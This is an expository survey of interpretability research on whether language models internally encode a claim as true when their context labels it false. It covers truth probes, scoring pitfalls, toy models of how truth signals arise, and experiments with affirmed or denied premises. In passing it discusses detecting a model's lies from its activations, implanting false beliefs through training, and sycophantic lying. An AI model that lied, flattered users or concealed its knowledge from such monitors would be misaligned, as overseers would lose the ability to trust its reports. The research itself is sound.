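# Separating what a language model internally represents as true from what its context asserts

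## What it means to encode a claim as true while the text calls it false

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it, and it learns many facts in the process. The text a user later gives it may repeat those facts, contradict them or mark them as wrong. Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks compute between input and output, want to know whether a model internally separates what it learned in training from what the text claims. The answer matters to anyone trying to detect a model's lies from its internal activity, or to recover something it has learned but is not stating.

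A model might read the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in three settings. In the first, the sentence appears alone. In the second, it comes right after the words "The next statement is false." In the third, a confused traveller says it in a short story whose narrator has explained that the capital of France is Lyon. The sentence is true in the real world in all three settings, but a model could reasonably compute different things about it in each.

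### Three verdicts on one sentence

A model might represent whether the sentence is true in the world. If so, it should represent the sentence as true in all three settings, since neither a label nor a story changes the facts about France. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses "truth" only in this sense, to mean the factual correctness of a plain declarative statement.

A model might also represent whether the sentence is true according to the text. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, call this contextual truthfulness and include fiction in it. A model that faithfully follows a false context meets this standard but fails the factual one. The model might also represent the answer that the task calls for, which depends on the question as much as on the statement.

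| Setting | True in the world? | True according to the text? | Expected answer to "What is the capital of France?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sentence | Yes | Yes, nothing contradicts it | Paris |
| After "The next statement is false" | Yes | No | Paris, unless the task is to go along with the label |
| Inside the Lyon story | Yes | No | Lyon if the question is about the story, otherwise Paris |

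The expected answer can differ from both what is true in the world and what the text says is true. If a user writes "Answer incorrectly: what is the capital of France?", the task calls for something like "Lyon" even though world and text agree on Paris. Marks and Tegmark treat such cases as compliance and set them aside. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival, so the expected answer differs from the true bit only with a rival. The model's actual answer may also differ from the expected one, because a model can fail to do what the task asks.

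What a model encodes as true can still be false. A model trained on poor sources, for example, may have stored the wrong capital for a country. For this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend starting with questions whose answers are settled and which the model can be expected to have learned. The claim that Paris is the capital of France qualifies, but a disputed claim about the benefits of multivitamins would not.

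### Where a verdict could sit

Stored knowledge is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use does not change. The context is all the text available to the model when it processes a statement, including instructions and earlier conversation turns. A falsity label is any wording that marks a claim as false, such as "this statement is incorrect".

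To find out whether a model is representing a claim as true while it processes a text, we look at its activations rather than its weights or the context. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of one) at each layer. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network transforms the result. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and passes it to the next layer. If the model uses thousands of numbers per token, the residual stream at layer 12 over the full stop of the Paris sentence is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

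Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this to an older philosophical distinction between dispositional and occurrent states. A person has a dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and is in an occurrent state when judging it to be so at a given moment. Chalmers places dispositional states in a network's weights and occurrent states in its activations. The question about falsity labels is then whether a model whose weights encode a claim as true still represents it as true in its activations when the context denies it.

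Information in these models moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so putting "The next statement is false" before the Paris sentence can alter the activations over every word of that sentence. If the denial comes afterwards, as in "That last statement was false", it can only change what the model computes from that point on.

### Fitting and scoring a truth probe

A truth probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that separates true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. To fit one, researchers run the model on many statements they know to be true or false, typically Marks and Tegmark's sets of plain sentences about cities, translations and numbers. They record the activation at one layer for each statement's last token, because the activation there can depend on everything before it. The truth direction is the direction in activation space along which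 the probe separates true statements from false ones.

The commonest probe is logistic regression. For an activation x it computes

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing w and b to make the following loss small, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

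−(1/N) Σ [ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ].

Training penalizes confident mistakes the most. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a fairly typical method. It subtracts the average activation from every case, drops the bias term b so that the direction passes through the origin, fits on 70% of the statements and tests on the remaining 30%.

The other common probe involves no optimisation at all. It takes the mean activation of the true statements, μ₊, and subtracts the mean of the false ones, μ₋:

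θ = μ₊ − μ₋, and then p(x) = σ(θ · x).

Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing. For new cases drawn from the same distribution as the fitting data, they add a correction that replaces θ · x with θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance of the activations around their group means. Both methods need labelled statements. Contrast-consistent search instead looks, without labels, for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

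A toy example with invented numbers shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose activations had only two dimensions. The first tracks the model's stored verdict on whether a sentence is true. The second tracks how strongly the surrounding text supports the sentence, and it is slightly higher for true statements even when there is no surrounding text.

| Bare statement | Truth | Activation | θ · x | p(x) |
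|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Rome is the capital of Italy | true | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Milan is the capital of Italy | false | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.05 |

The true mean is (1, 0.5) and the false mean is (−1, −0.5), so their difference is θ = (2, 1). When a straight line can separate the groups perfectly and nothing penalises large weights, logistic regression converges to the direction that separates them with the widest gap, which here is (1, 0). Both probes classify all four statements correctly.

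If "The next statement is false" comes before the Paris sentence, and the denial subtracts 4 from the second number, the activation becomes (1, −4). The difference-of-means probe gives 2 − 4 = −2, a probability of 0.12, and classifies the sentence as false. The logistic regression probe uses only the first number and still classifies it as true. No one could have predicted this disagreement from the four bare statements.

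Logistic regression is not always better than taking the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark describe the reverse situation, in which another feature varies independently of truth but its direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. The feature averages out of the two means, so their difference points the right way, while logistic regression tilts to avoid the interference. In the toy case, the problem is the fitting data. For bare statements, "true in the world", "true according to the text" and "the answer the task calls for" are the same label on every example, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Even if a probe fitted on these statements does well on held-out statements of the same kind, the fit doesn't determine which label it will track when the labels differ. The obvious remedy is to fit on cases where they disagree.

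The usual score for a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as one half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The four bare statements make four true–false pairs, and both probes order every pair correctly, so both score 1.0.

AUROC measures only how a probe ranks statements, so it can miss a shift that lowers all their scores equally. If a falsity label precedes all four statements and lowers each one's score by 4, the difference-of-means probe assigns all of them, including the true ones, a probability below 0.5. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the true statements as false, but its AUROC is still 1.0. This is a reason to look at thresholds and gaps as well.

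AUROCs below 0.5 are also easy to misread. Suppose the text denies the two true statements and affirms the two false ones, adding 4 to the second number of each. The difference-of-means scores are then −2 and −1 for the true pair and 2 and 1 for the false pair, and the AUROC is 0. A probe that ranks every pair backwards carries as much information as one that ranks every pair correctly, and reversing its sign gives an AUROC of 1.0, so the 0 doesn't mean that the truth has vanished from the model. Jayabahu shows that when two labels are exact opposites, a probe's AUROCs against them must add up to one, so on these cases an AUROC of 0 for truth in the world is an AUROC of 1 for truth according to the text.

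A truth probe's high score also needs a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements, not the model's activations. The better word patterns alone predict which statements are true, the weaker the probe's score is as evidence that the model encodes truth.

### The two forms of "flagged false, encoded true"

A claim is "flagged false, encoded true" when the text marks it as false but the model's activations represent it as true or the model later acts as if it were true. This state has two forms, which raise rather different problems.

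In the prompt form, the context contains the denial. When the prompt is "The next statement is false. Paris is the capital of France", the model's activations still encode the claim about Paris as true. This need not be a defect, since a model that stopped encoding the fact whenever a user denied it would be hard to rely on. A person who follows a novel without forgetting real geography is in a somewhat similar position.

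The mismatch is more troubling when it comes from training. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of invented articles in which Lyon is the capital of France, each under a banner warning that the article is false. Later a user asks about French ministries, with no banner in the context, and the model directs the user to Lyon. The model learned the claim from text that marked it as false or unreliable, yet its stored judgment has changed to treat the claim as true. Several explanations are possible. For example, the model may never have connected the banner to the claim, or it may have stored both but failed to apply the banner when answering.

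"Treats as true" needs a standard, since a model could repeat "Lyon" without adopting the claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose one called belief depth. It asks whether the model uses the claim in reasoning that is only indirectly related to it, whether the claim survives scrutiny and direct challenge, and whether its internal representation resembles that of ordinary knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, want a model to take a claim in its prompt as known. They count an answer that attributes the claim to the prompt as a failure, because the model is then following the text and has not adopted the claim. When they write that a model believes a fact, they mean that it behaves as if it does.

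### What would show that the state exists

For the prompt form, one probe should recover "true in the world" and another "false according to the text" at the same word position in the labelled Paris sentence. Reading one verdict early in the sentence and the other at the full stop would not be enough, since the model might have overwritten the first with the second by then. The weights would still hold the fact, and the model could retrieve it to answer a later question, but it would not be representing both verdicts at once.

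A probe for whether the text calls a claim false might only be detecting the word "false" a few tokens back, so the denials need to vary in wording, and some should come from a story with no explicit label. A probe for whether the model represents the claim as true cannot rely on a copy of the input in this way, provided that nothing in the prompt gives the answer away. In Jayabahu's main game, the prompt states the secret bit outright, and Jayabahu grants that a probe may be reading a retained copy of it.

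Each verdict must also be able to vary without the other, so true and false statements must each be both affirmed and denied. With the toy numbers, this gives eight cases. The direction (1, 0) has an AUROC of 1.0 for truth in the world and 0.5 for truth according to the text, as a direction that reads only the stored verdict should. The difference-of-means direction has an AUROC of 0.75 for truth in the world, and it might pass for a decent truth probe if nobody also computed its AUROC for the text's verdict, which is 1.0.

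Testing the last requirement, that the model uses each verdict, takes intervention. Researchers can shift the activations along a verdict's direction, or remove the information there, and see what changes. Shifting the world verdict towards "false" should change the model's reply to "Leaving the label aside, what is the capital of France?" but not its reply to "Does the text endorse this sentence?". Shifting the text verdict should change only the second reply.

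In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways a model might draw inferences from a premise that the text marks as "incorrect". Suppose the premise is that Paris is the capital of France. The model might accept the marking and become less inclined to conclude that France is governed from Paris. Or it might rely on its own verdict about the premise, in which case the marking should make no difference. No model can fully do both for the same inference, but one that held both its own verdict and the text's could do either, depending on what the question required.

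The training form needs a different test because the warning is no longer in the context. This test has to check whether the model can recall that the Lyon articles carried a warning, and whether recalling it changes how the model uses the claim.

### Why a readable signal is not yet a belief

A probe shows that information is present in the activations. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds two conditions for an activation to count as representing a property. The system must use the information for its task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if a model has wrongly stored Sydney as the capital of Australia, a signal that expresses its belief should read "true" for Sydney. If the signal read "false" while the model still always answered "Sydney", it would be tracking something other than the information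 that guides the model.

A probe may also have found a property other than truth. True claims tend to be widely believed, easy to verify online, or likely as text, and these properties can be nearly impossible to separate from truth even on well-chosen fitting data. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own probes may follow coherence or likelihood. A probe fitted only on affirmative sentences might respond to the close association between "Paris" and "France", which remains when the sentence is negated.

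Herrmann and Levinstein offer four criteria for calling a representation belief-like, all of them matters of degree. It should be accurate where the model can be expected to know the facts. It should be coherent, so that a paraphrase of "Paris is the capital of France" gets the same verdict as the original and its negation gets the opposite one. The same method of reading it should work across subjects, such as capitals, rivers and arithmetic. And the model should use it in producing its output. The coherence criterion is hard to apply when the text labels a claim false, because a signal that flips with the label is coherent only as a record of the text, not of the world. One has to decide which of the two the signal is meant to be before applying the criterion.

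Even a signal that met all four might not show which attitude the model takes toward a claim. Chalmers points out that a system can represent a proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. A model halfway through the Lyon story may well represent "Lyon is the capital of France" as something to suppose for the length of the story, and a high probe score would not distinguish this from belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a related distinction between a model knowing a fact and people learning the fact from the model. Being able to extract "Paris" from a network's internal states doesn't show that the network believes it, since people can also get the answer from an encyclopedia, which has no beliefs.

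*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a pragmatic approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. This works reasonably well for people and animals, whose beliefs are fairly stable across situations. Language models change far more with context, and they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. A model that answers "Lyon" throughout the story might have changed its view of France or might be following the story correctly, and we can only tell which by asking it questions outside the story.

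## Theory: why a model would learn a truth signal that depends on its context

A language model's training data doesn't label sentences as true or false, and on a page from a conspiracy forum, the best prediction of the next token often makes the sentence false. It is therefore a little surprising that truth probes work at all. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) offers an explanation that ties the truth signal to context. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

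If a text that makes one false claim is more likely to make others, a model predicts better when it estimates how reliable the current text is. When a text claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that recognises the claim as false can assign a higher probability to the text later calling the Earth flat. The truth or falsity of the first claim is useful to the model only as evidence about what comes next.

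### Do false statements cluster?

Ravfogel and colleagues checked the hypothesis on real text using the corpus that Li, Peng and colleagues released in *MAVEN-FACT* (2024), which labels whether each event happened. They kept the 71,274 event mentions with certain labels, from 2,913 documents. About 2% of these mentions (0.0209) were certain-false, meaning they were labeled as events that certainly did not happen. If certain-false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. This means that when one mention is certain-false, the chance that another in the same document is too rises from roughly 2% to 4%.

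The clustering is real, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Li and colleagues had annotators judge each event from the text alone, so "certain-false" marks an event that the text describes as not having happened. "The army did not attack" contains a certain-false attack, but the sentence may well be true. The check therefore shows that explicit denials cluster. The documents are also Wikipedia articles according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), although Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles. Wikipedia is unlikely to contain clusters of misinformation. A better test would count claims that are false about the world, in text from sources of mixed quality. I would expect the hypothesis to pass that test.

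### A world of four-token texts

In natural text, truth is correlated with style, topic and word frequency, so Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language without those cues. Every text has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. An example is "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British", with each phrase counted as one token. Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x).

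Before producing a text, the generator draws a truth bit T, hidden from the model, which is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. If T = 1, both attributes are correct. If T = 0, the generator picks both at random from the set of all attributes, A. A subject's "true" attribute here is only the one that most often follows it in training, so a sufficiently popular misconception would count as true.

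Now suppose the model has read the first three tokens and has to predict the fourth. If it has memorised the facts but ignores T, its best policy is to give "British" a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A| and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/|A|. When there are many attributes, its average loss in bits is close to

L(without T) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂[(1 − ρ)/|A|] = H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂|A|.

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. A model that knows T has no loss on true texts, where the answer is certain. On false texts every attribute is equally likely and its loss is log₂|A|. On average this comes to

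L(with T) = (1 − ρ) log₂|A|.

The difference is H₂(ρ), so the gain from knowing whether the text is truthful equals the model's prior uncertainty about it. For ρ = 0.8 the gain is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits per text. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and falls to 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. The model can achieve nearly all of this gain because the first pair reveals T unless a random attribute happens to match the correct one, which has a probability of only 1/|A|.

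### Comparing the attribute read with the attribute recalled

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues study has one layer. Each token has an input vector e and an output vector u, which represents the token as a candidate prediction. All these vectors are orthogonal to one another. Attention multiplies the input vector of each token so far by a learned matrix W and takes the unweighted average of the results. The network adds this average to the current token's input vector and position vector. Normalization then divides the sum by its length.

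During training, W comes to treat subjects and attributes in opposite ways:

W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

The coefficients are all positive, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs. A subject subtracts itself and adds its correct attribute, while an attribute adds its proper subject and subtracts itself. With every coefficient set to 1, the pair "France, Paris" gives

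(−France + Paris) + (France − Paris) = 0.

The attribute recalled from memory cancels the attribute read from the text. For "France, Rome" nothing cancels:

(−France + Paris) + (Italy − Rome).

Four terms of length 1 remain, so the squared length is 4. In general, the squared length of a false pair exceeds that of a true pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

A linear probe can't use this difference yet. Swapping the capitals in the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome gives two false pairs, France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Because the layer has so far only added contributions together, the activations for the two true pairs sum to the same vector as those for the two false pairs. Any linear score therefore has the same total over both groups, and it cannot put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

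Normalization solves the problem by making the difference in length detectable with a linear probe. At the token y, the total is the sum of the token's own vector and its position vector, each of length 1, plus half of the sum above, since attention averages over two tokens. (This leaves out W's effect on the position vectors, which can cancel at this token.) The squared length is 2 for the true pair and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for the false one. Dividing by the length reduces the position component from 1 to 0.71 for the true pair and 0.58 for the false pair, so a threshold between these values separates every true pair from every false one.

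The same division changes the next prediction. At x′, with the same simplifications, "British" scores 0.27 after a true first pair, and no other attribute scores above 0. After "France, Rome", "British" and the leftover "Paris" both score 0.24. The network's probabilities depend on the gaps between scores, so it predicts "British" confidently after the true pair but not after the false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this tie follows from the structure of W.

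### Memorising first, judging later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all of a one-layer network, including its token vectors and attention, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that stage it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even when the first pair was false. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network began to lower its confidence after false pairs.

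This order makes sense because a model has to recall "Paris" before it can detect that "Rome" doesn't match. The size of the gain from the signal may also matter. The signal took longer to appear as ρ rose, but it still appeared at 0.999, where I calculate the gain at only about 0.01 bits. At ρ = 1, there are no false texts and so nothing to gain. The fully trained network never developed the signal there, but the simpler network with fixed attention did, apparently as a by-product of learning the facts.

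When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on ordinary English sentences, pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false, the models went through the same two phases. As a harder test, they looked for something similar in a model trained on web text that nobody had arranged this way. They examined training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using prompts of four factual statements in which the first three were either all true or all false. The probe had to classify the surrounding context as true or false.

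| Training step | Final facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC for the context's truth | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

The phases overlap here. The probe improves while the model is still learning facts, perhaps because web text keeps supplying new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also did not find that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. So the toy model may correctly describe the incentive and roughly the order of learning, but not the circuit in large models.

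They also tested whether false context changes what a finished model predicts. They gave Llama-3-8B sentences about which language a person speaks, preceded by sentences that were all true or all false. Replacing two true sentences with two false ones increased the loss on the correct answer by 1.52 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), which makes that answer 4.55 times less likely. The test doesn't distinguish general distrust of the text from a narrower expectation that it gets languages wrong.

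A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the model's middle and late layers. Ravfogel and colleagues then multiplied the difference-of-means direction at layer 11 by 3 and added it at every position. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. The direction therefore affects the model's output, which is one requirement for a belief-like representation.

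### Stored facts and context should both move the signal

On this account, a model computes the signal by comparing a claim with stored knowledge, and uses it to judge the text. Both stored knowledge and the text should therefore affect the signal. To illustrate this, we extend the toy arithmetic to the fourth token, y′, and let attention average over all four tokens. The position component is then 0.71 if both claims are true, 0.67 if either one is false, and 0.63 if both are false.

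A probe on this component would give the same score to "Paris is the capital of France" after a false claim and to a false claim after a true one, so no threshold classifies both correctly. A large model need not average memory and context this crudely, and may carry them in different attention heads. But training on the toy world's texts does not push a model to keep the two separate, because the claims in a text are almost always both true or both false. This is the aliasing problem from the previous section, but here it affects the model's training as well as the probe's.

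The stored fact remains in the toy model even when the text contradicts it. After "France's capital, Rome", the leftover terms still include "Paris", which a true sentence would have cancelled. The right answer may therefore be recoverable even when the text makes the truth signal read "false", and a probe for the answer could succeed where a truth probe fails.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) offers some support for the role of context in larger models. In its experiments, adding context changed the truth direction and generally widened the separation between true and false statements, and relevant context usually had a larger effect than random context. But relevant context isn't necessarily reliable, so comparing it with random context doesn't show whether untruthful context in particular pulls the signal towards "false".

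### Labels, negation, speakers and fiction

The four-token world has no labels that mark statements as false, and it isn't obvious what the hypothesis predicts about them. A fact-checking page may list a dozen false claims and mark each one as false. Every claim contradicts what the model has stored, but the page is reliable, so a good predictor should expect its next unmarked statement to be true. The false claims would be evidence against the page if they were unmarked, but marking them correctly is evidence in its favour. To use this evidence, the model would have to combine the label with what it has stored about the claim, which the toy network never has to do.

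Negation raises a similar problem. "Rome is not the capital of France" is true, but it contains the same mismatched subject and attribute as the false sentence "Rome is the capital of France". The toy mechanism only compares pairs, so without some further step it would treat the two sentences alike.

The toy texts also have no speakers. In a news report that quotes a liar, the quotation and the reporter's own sentences deserve different levels of trust, and a single truth bit for the whole text cannot represent that difference. When a model is asked to play a character, it is also unclear whether the signal tracks the character's reliability or the model's own.

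Fiction also differs from the toy world in that its falsehoods are consistent. In the story where Lyon is the capital of France, the next mention of the capital will probably be Lyon again, not a random city. Conspiracy theories have some of this consistency too. Suppose we change the toy world so that every subject has one fixed wrong attribute, used whenever T = 0. A model that predicts without using T then has two candidates, with probabilities ρ and 1 − ρ, while a model that conditions on T has no uncertainty. The gain from conditioning on T is still H₂(ρ), but to get it, the model now has to predict the other answer when T = 0, not just lower the probability of the correct one.

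There is evidence that the consistency of errors matters during training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the correct solution received 59.0% of the total probability that an 86-million-parameter model assigned to it and all the possible errors. Reproducing the training frequencies would have given 50%. When a single systematic rule generated the errors, the correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across model sizes, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being shorter. With one false rule of a different design, the correct solution still received the larger share, so consistency doesn't fully explain the results. These measurements of output probabilities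 don't show what the models represent, but they are a reason for caution about a theory in which all falsehoods are random.

A single truth direction may be too simple for such cases. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models have truth directions ranging from very general to specific to one domain, and they test fictional truth as a separate type. Their probes transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

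### Truthful and untruthful personas

An older account starts from who wrote a text rather than what it claims. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that models group the writers in their training data into personas. Writers who tend to be truthful share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can use these features to infer what kind of writer produced a text and continue it as that writer would.

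Their first piece of evidence is that a model's truthfulness is partly predictable before it answers. They gave Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. A linear probe on the activations for the question alone predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65%. That is better than guessing, but not by enough to suggest that the model has two clearly separate states, one truthful and one untruthful.

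Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. They interpret this as the model learning which persona to adopt, since the training facts had no bearing on the test questions. The paper acknowledges that part of the gain may come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often correct because many of the benchmark's questions contain a false assumption.

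One experiment used synthetic arithmetic data so that the training data could be completely controlled. Each text names an agent and gives an equation, and each operator has a true and a false meaning. For example, "op(3, 2)" might be 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. When some agents were truthful across all operators, the trained model applied the true meaning for a truthful agent even on an operator that had never appeared with that agent in training. When each agent was truthful about different operators, the model did not clearly generalize in this way.

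The falsehoods in this world are consistent, and the model appears to handle them by computing both the true and the false answer. Just before the answer, one probe recovered the true result and another recovered the false one, for both truthful and untruthful agents. For the least truthful agent, the probe for the true result was 93% accurate, compared with 48% for a control probe that predicted the result of an unrelated operation. This looks like a small-scale case of "flagged false, encoded true", with the agent's name as the flag. But even untruthful agents occasionally gave the true answer, so the model needed both answers to predict well. The result may therefore not carry over to text in which a speaker is always wrong.

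Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona idea, and the two accounts are compatible. They differ in what the model needs to judge a text. A model can infer a persona from a name, a style or the way a question is put, before anyone has made a claim. The four-token world has no such cues, so the model has to check at least one claim against memory. A text that states only well-known facts in the style of a conspiracy forum would distinguish the two accounts, since the style should lower the truth signal on the persona account and the facts should raise it on Ravfogel and colleagues' account. Falsity labels fit more easily into the persona account. Joshi and colleagues suggest that annotations on fact-checking sites might help a model learn which statements belong to truthful sources, in which case the labels would help form the truth signal.

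## Probing single prompts in which a premise is affirmed, denied or contradicted

If a model treats a claim as false because it is labelled false in the prompt, it should draw different inferences from the claim than if it relies on its own estimate of whether the claim is true. Schouten and colleagues tested which happens by using truth probes on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and on two versions of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

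The prompts contain one or more premises, each marked "correct" or "incorrect", followed by a hypothesis. Some prompts come from EntailmentBank, a collection of school science questions. For example, one premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis is a right or wrong answer to a question about when New York has its shortest days. The other prompts come from SNLI, whose sentences describe pictures that the model can't see. If the premise is that four children are playing in water, the hypothesis might be that the children are wet.

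### The premise effect and two opposed error scores

The researchers ran each hypothesis twice, once ending in "correct" and once in "incorrect", and recorded the activations at that last word, x⁺ and x⁻. They combined the two probe outputs into a single probability for the hypothesis:

p(h) = ½ [1 + p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)].

The premise effect is the change in this probability when an affirmed premise comes first. Writing q⁺ for a premise marked "correct" and q⁻ for the same premise marked "incorrect",

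PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h).

Two error scores then compare the denied premise with two different expectations:

E3 = max{ [p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, 0 }

E4 = | p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺) | / | PE |.

E3 measures the support that remains after a supporting premise is marked "incorrect". It is zero if the model accepts the label. E4 measures any difference the label makes, so it is zero if the model relies only on its own judgment of whether the premise is true.

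Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe gives "The French parliament sits in Paris" a probability of 0.50 with no premise and 0.80 after "Paris is the capital of France" is marked "correct". The premise effect is 0.30. The scores depend on where the probability ends up when the premise is marked "incorrect":

| Probability after "incorrect" (invented) | E3 | E4 | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
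| 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 | None |
| 0.59 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Removes most of the support |
| 0.44 | 0 | 1.2 | Turns the premise into evidence against the hypothesis |
| 0.86 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Strengthens the support, which is wrong on either expectation |

A low E4 doesn't by itself show that the model used its stored knowledge about Paris, because a model that failed to connect the word "incorrect" to the premise would also produce a low E4.

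### Science facts and unseen pictures

The results differ sharply between the two datasets. The table shows the most accurate of the logistic regression probes that Schouten and colleagues fitted on prompts with affirmed premises. An entailed hypothesis is one that the premises support.

| Model and dataset | Entailed, premise "correct" | Entailed, premise "incorrect" | Contradicted, premise "correct" | Contradicted, premise "incorrect" | E3 | E4 |
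|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, EntailmentBank | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Llama 2 13B, EntailmentBank | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, SNLI | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 13B, SNLI | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

(The error scores are trimmed averages over individual cases, so they don't follow from the average probabilities.)

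Labelling a premise "incorrect" removes most of its effect on the science questions but almost none of it on the picture descriptions from SNLI. We would expect the reverse if the models were relying on stored knowledge. The science premises are true, and a model may well have learned them, so its stored knowledge should have outweighed the label. For SNLI, the model has never seen the picture, so the label is its only information about whether the caption is right.

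The low E4 on SNLI therefore can't be a sign that the model's knowledge persists when the text denies it. More likely, the probe responds to how well the two sentences fit together. A caption about children playing in water fits a sentence about wet children whether or not the caption is accurate. The science result is more informative, because there the text's denial apparently outweighs what the model has learned about the premise. Some of the gap between right and wrong answers remains, at 0.60 against 0.40 for the smaller model. The label may have only a partial effect, or the model may have already learned the answers to some of the questions.

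Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where a probe could tell true hypotheses from false ones without being affected by the premises, but found none. Even when they fitted probes on prompts without premises, the probes' outputs shifted when premises were added. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo, which had further training to follow instructions, was more sensitive to the label than the original in the later layers. The researchers suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation.

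These findings concern the hypothesis, though, and nobody measured whether the model still encoded the denied premise as true. The scores would look the same even if the model still encoded "New York is in the northern hemisphere" as true but did not use it for this one inference.

### Premises that should not matter

The same experiments included premises that should have had no effect. One version replaced the premise with random letters, such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk", and another replaced it with an unrelated premise. Two further scores, E1 for random letters and E2 for unrelated premises, divide the resulting shift in the probe's output by the premise effect. A score of 1 means that the irrelevant premise shifted the output as much as the real one did.

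Probes fitted without premises often had E1 scores near 1. On the science questions, the most accurate logistic regression probe scored 1.04 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.80 for the larger one. Fitting on prompts with premises lowered these scores to 0.52 and 0.54, so gibberish still moved the probe about half as far as a relevant fact did.

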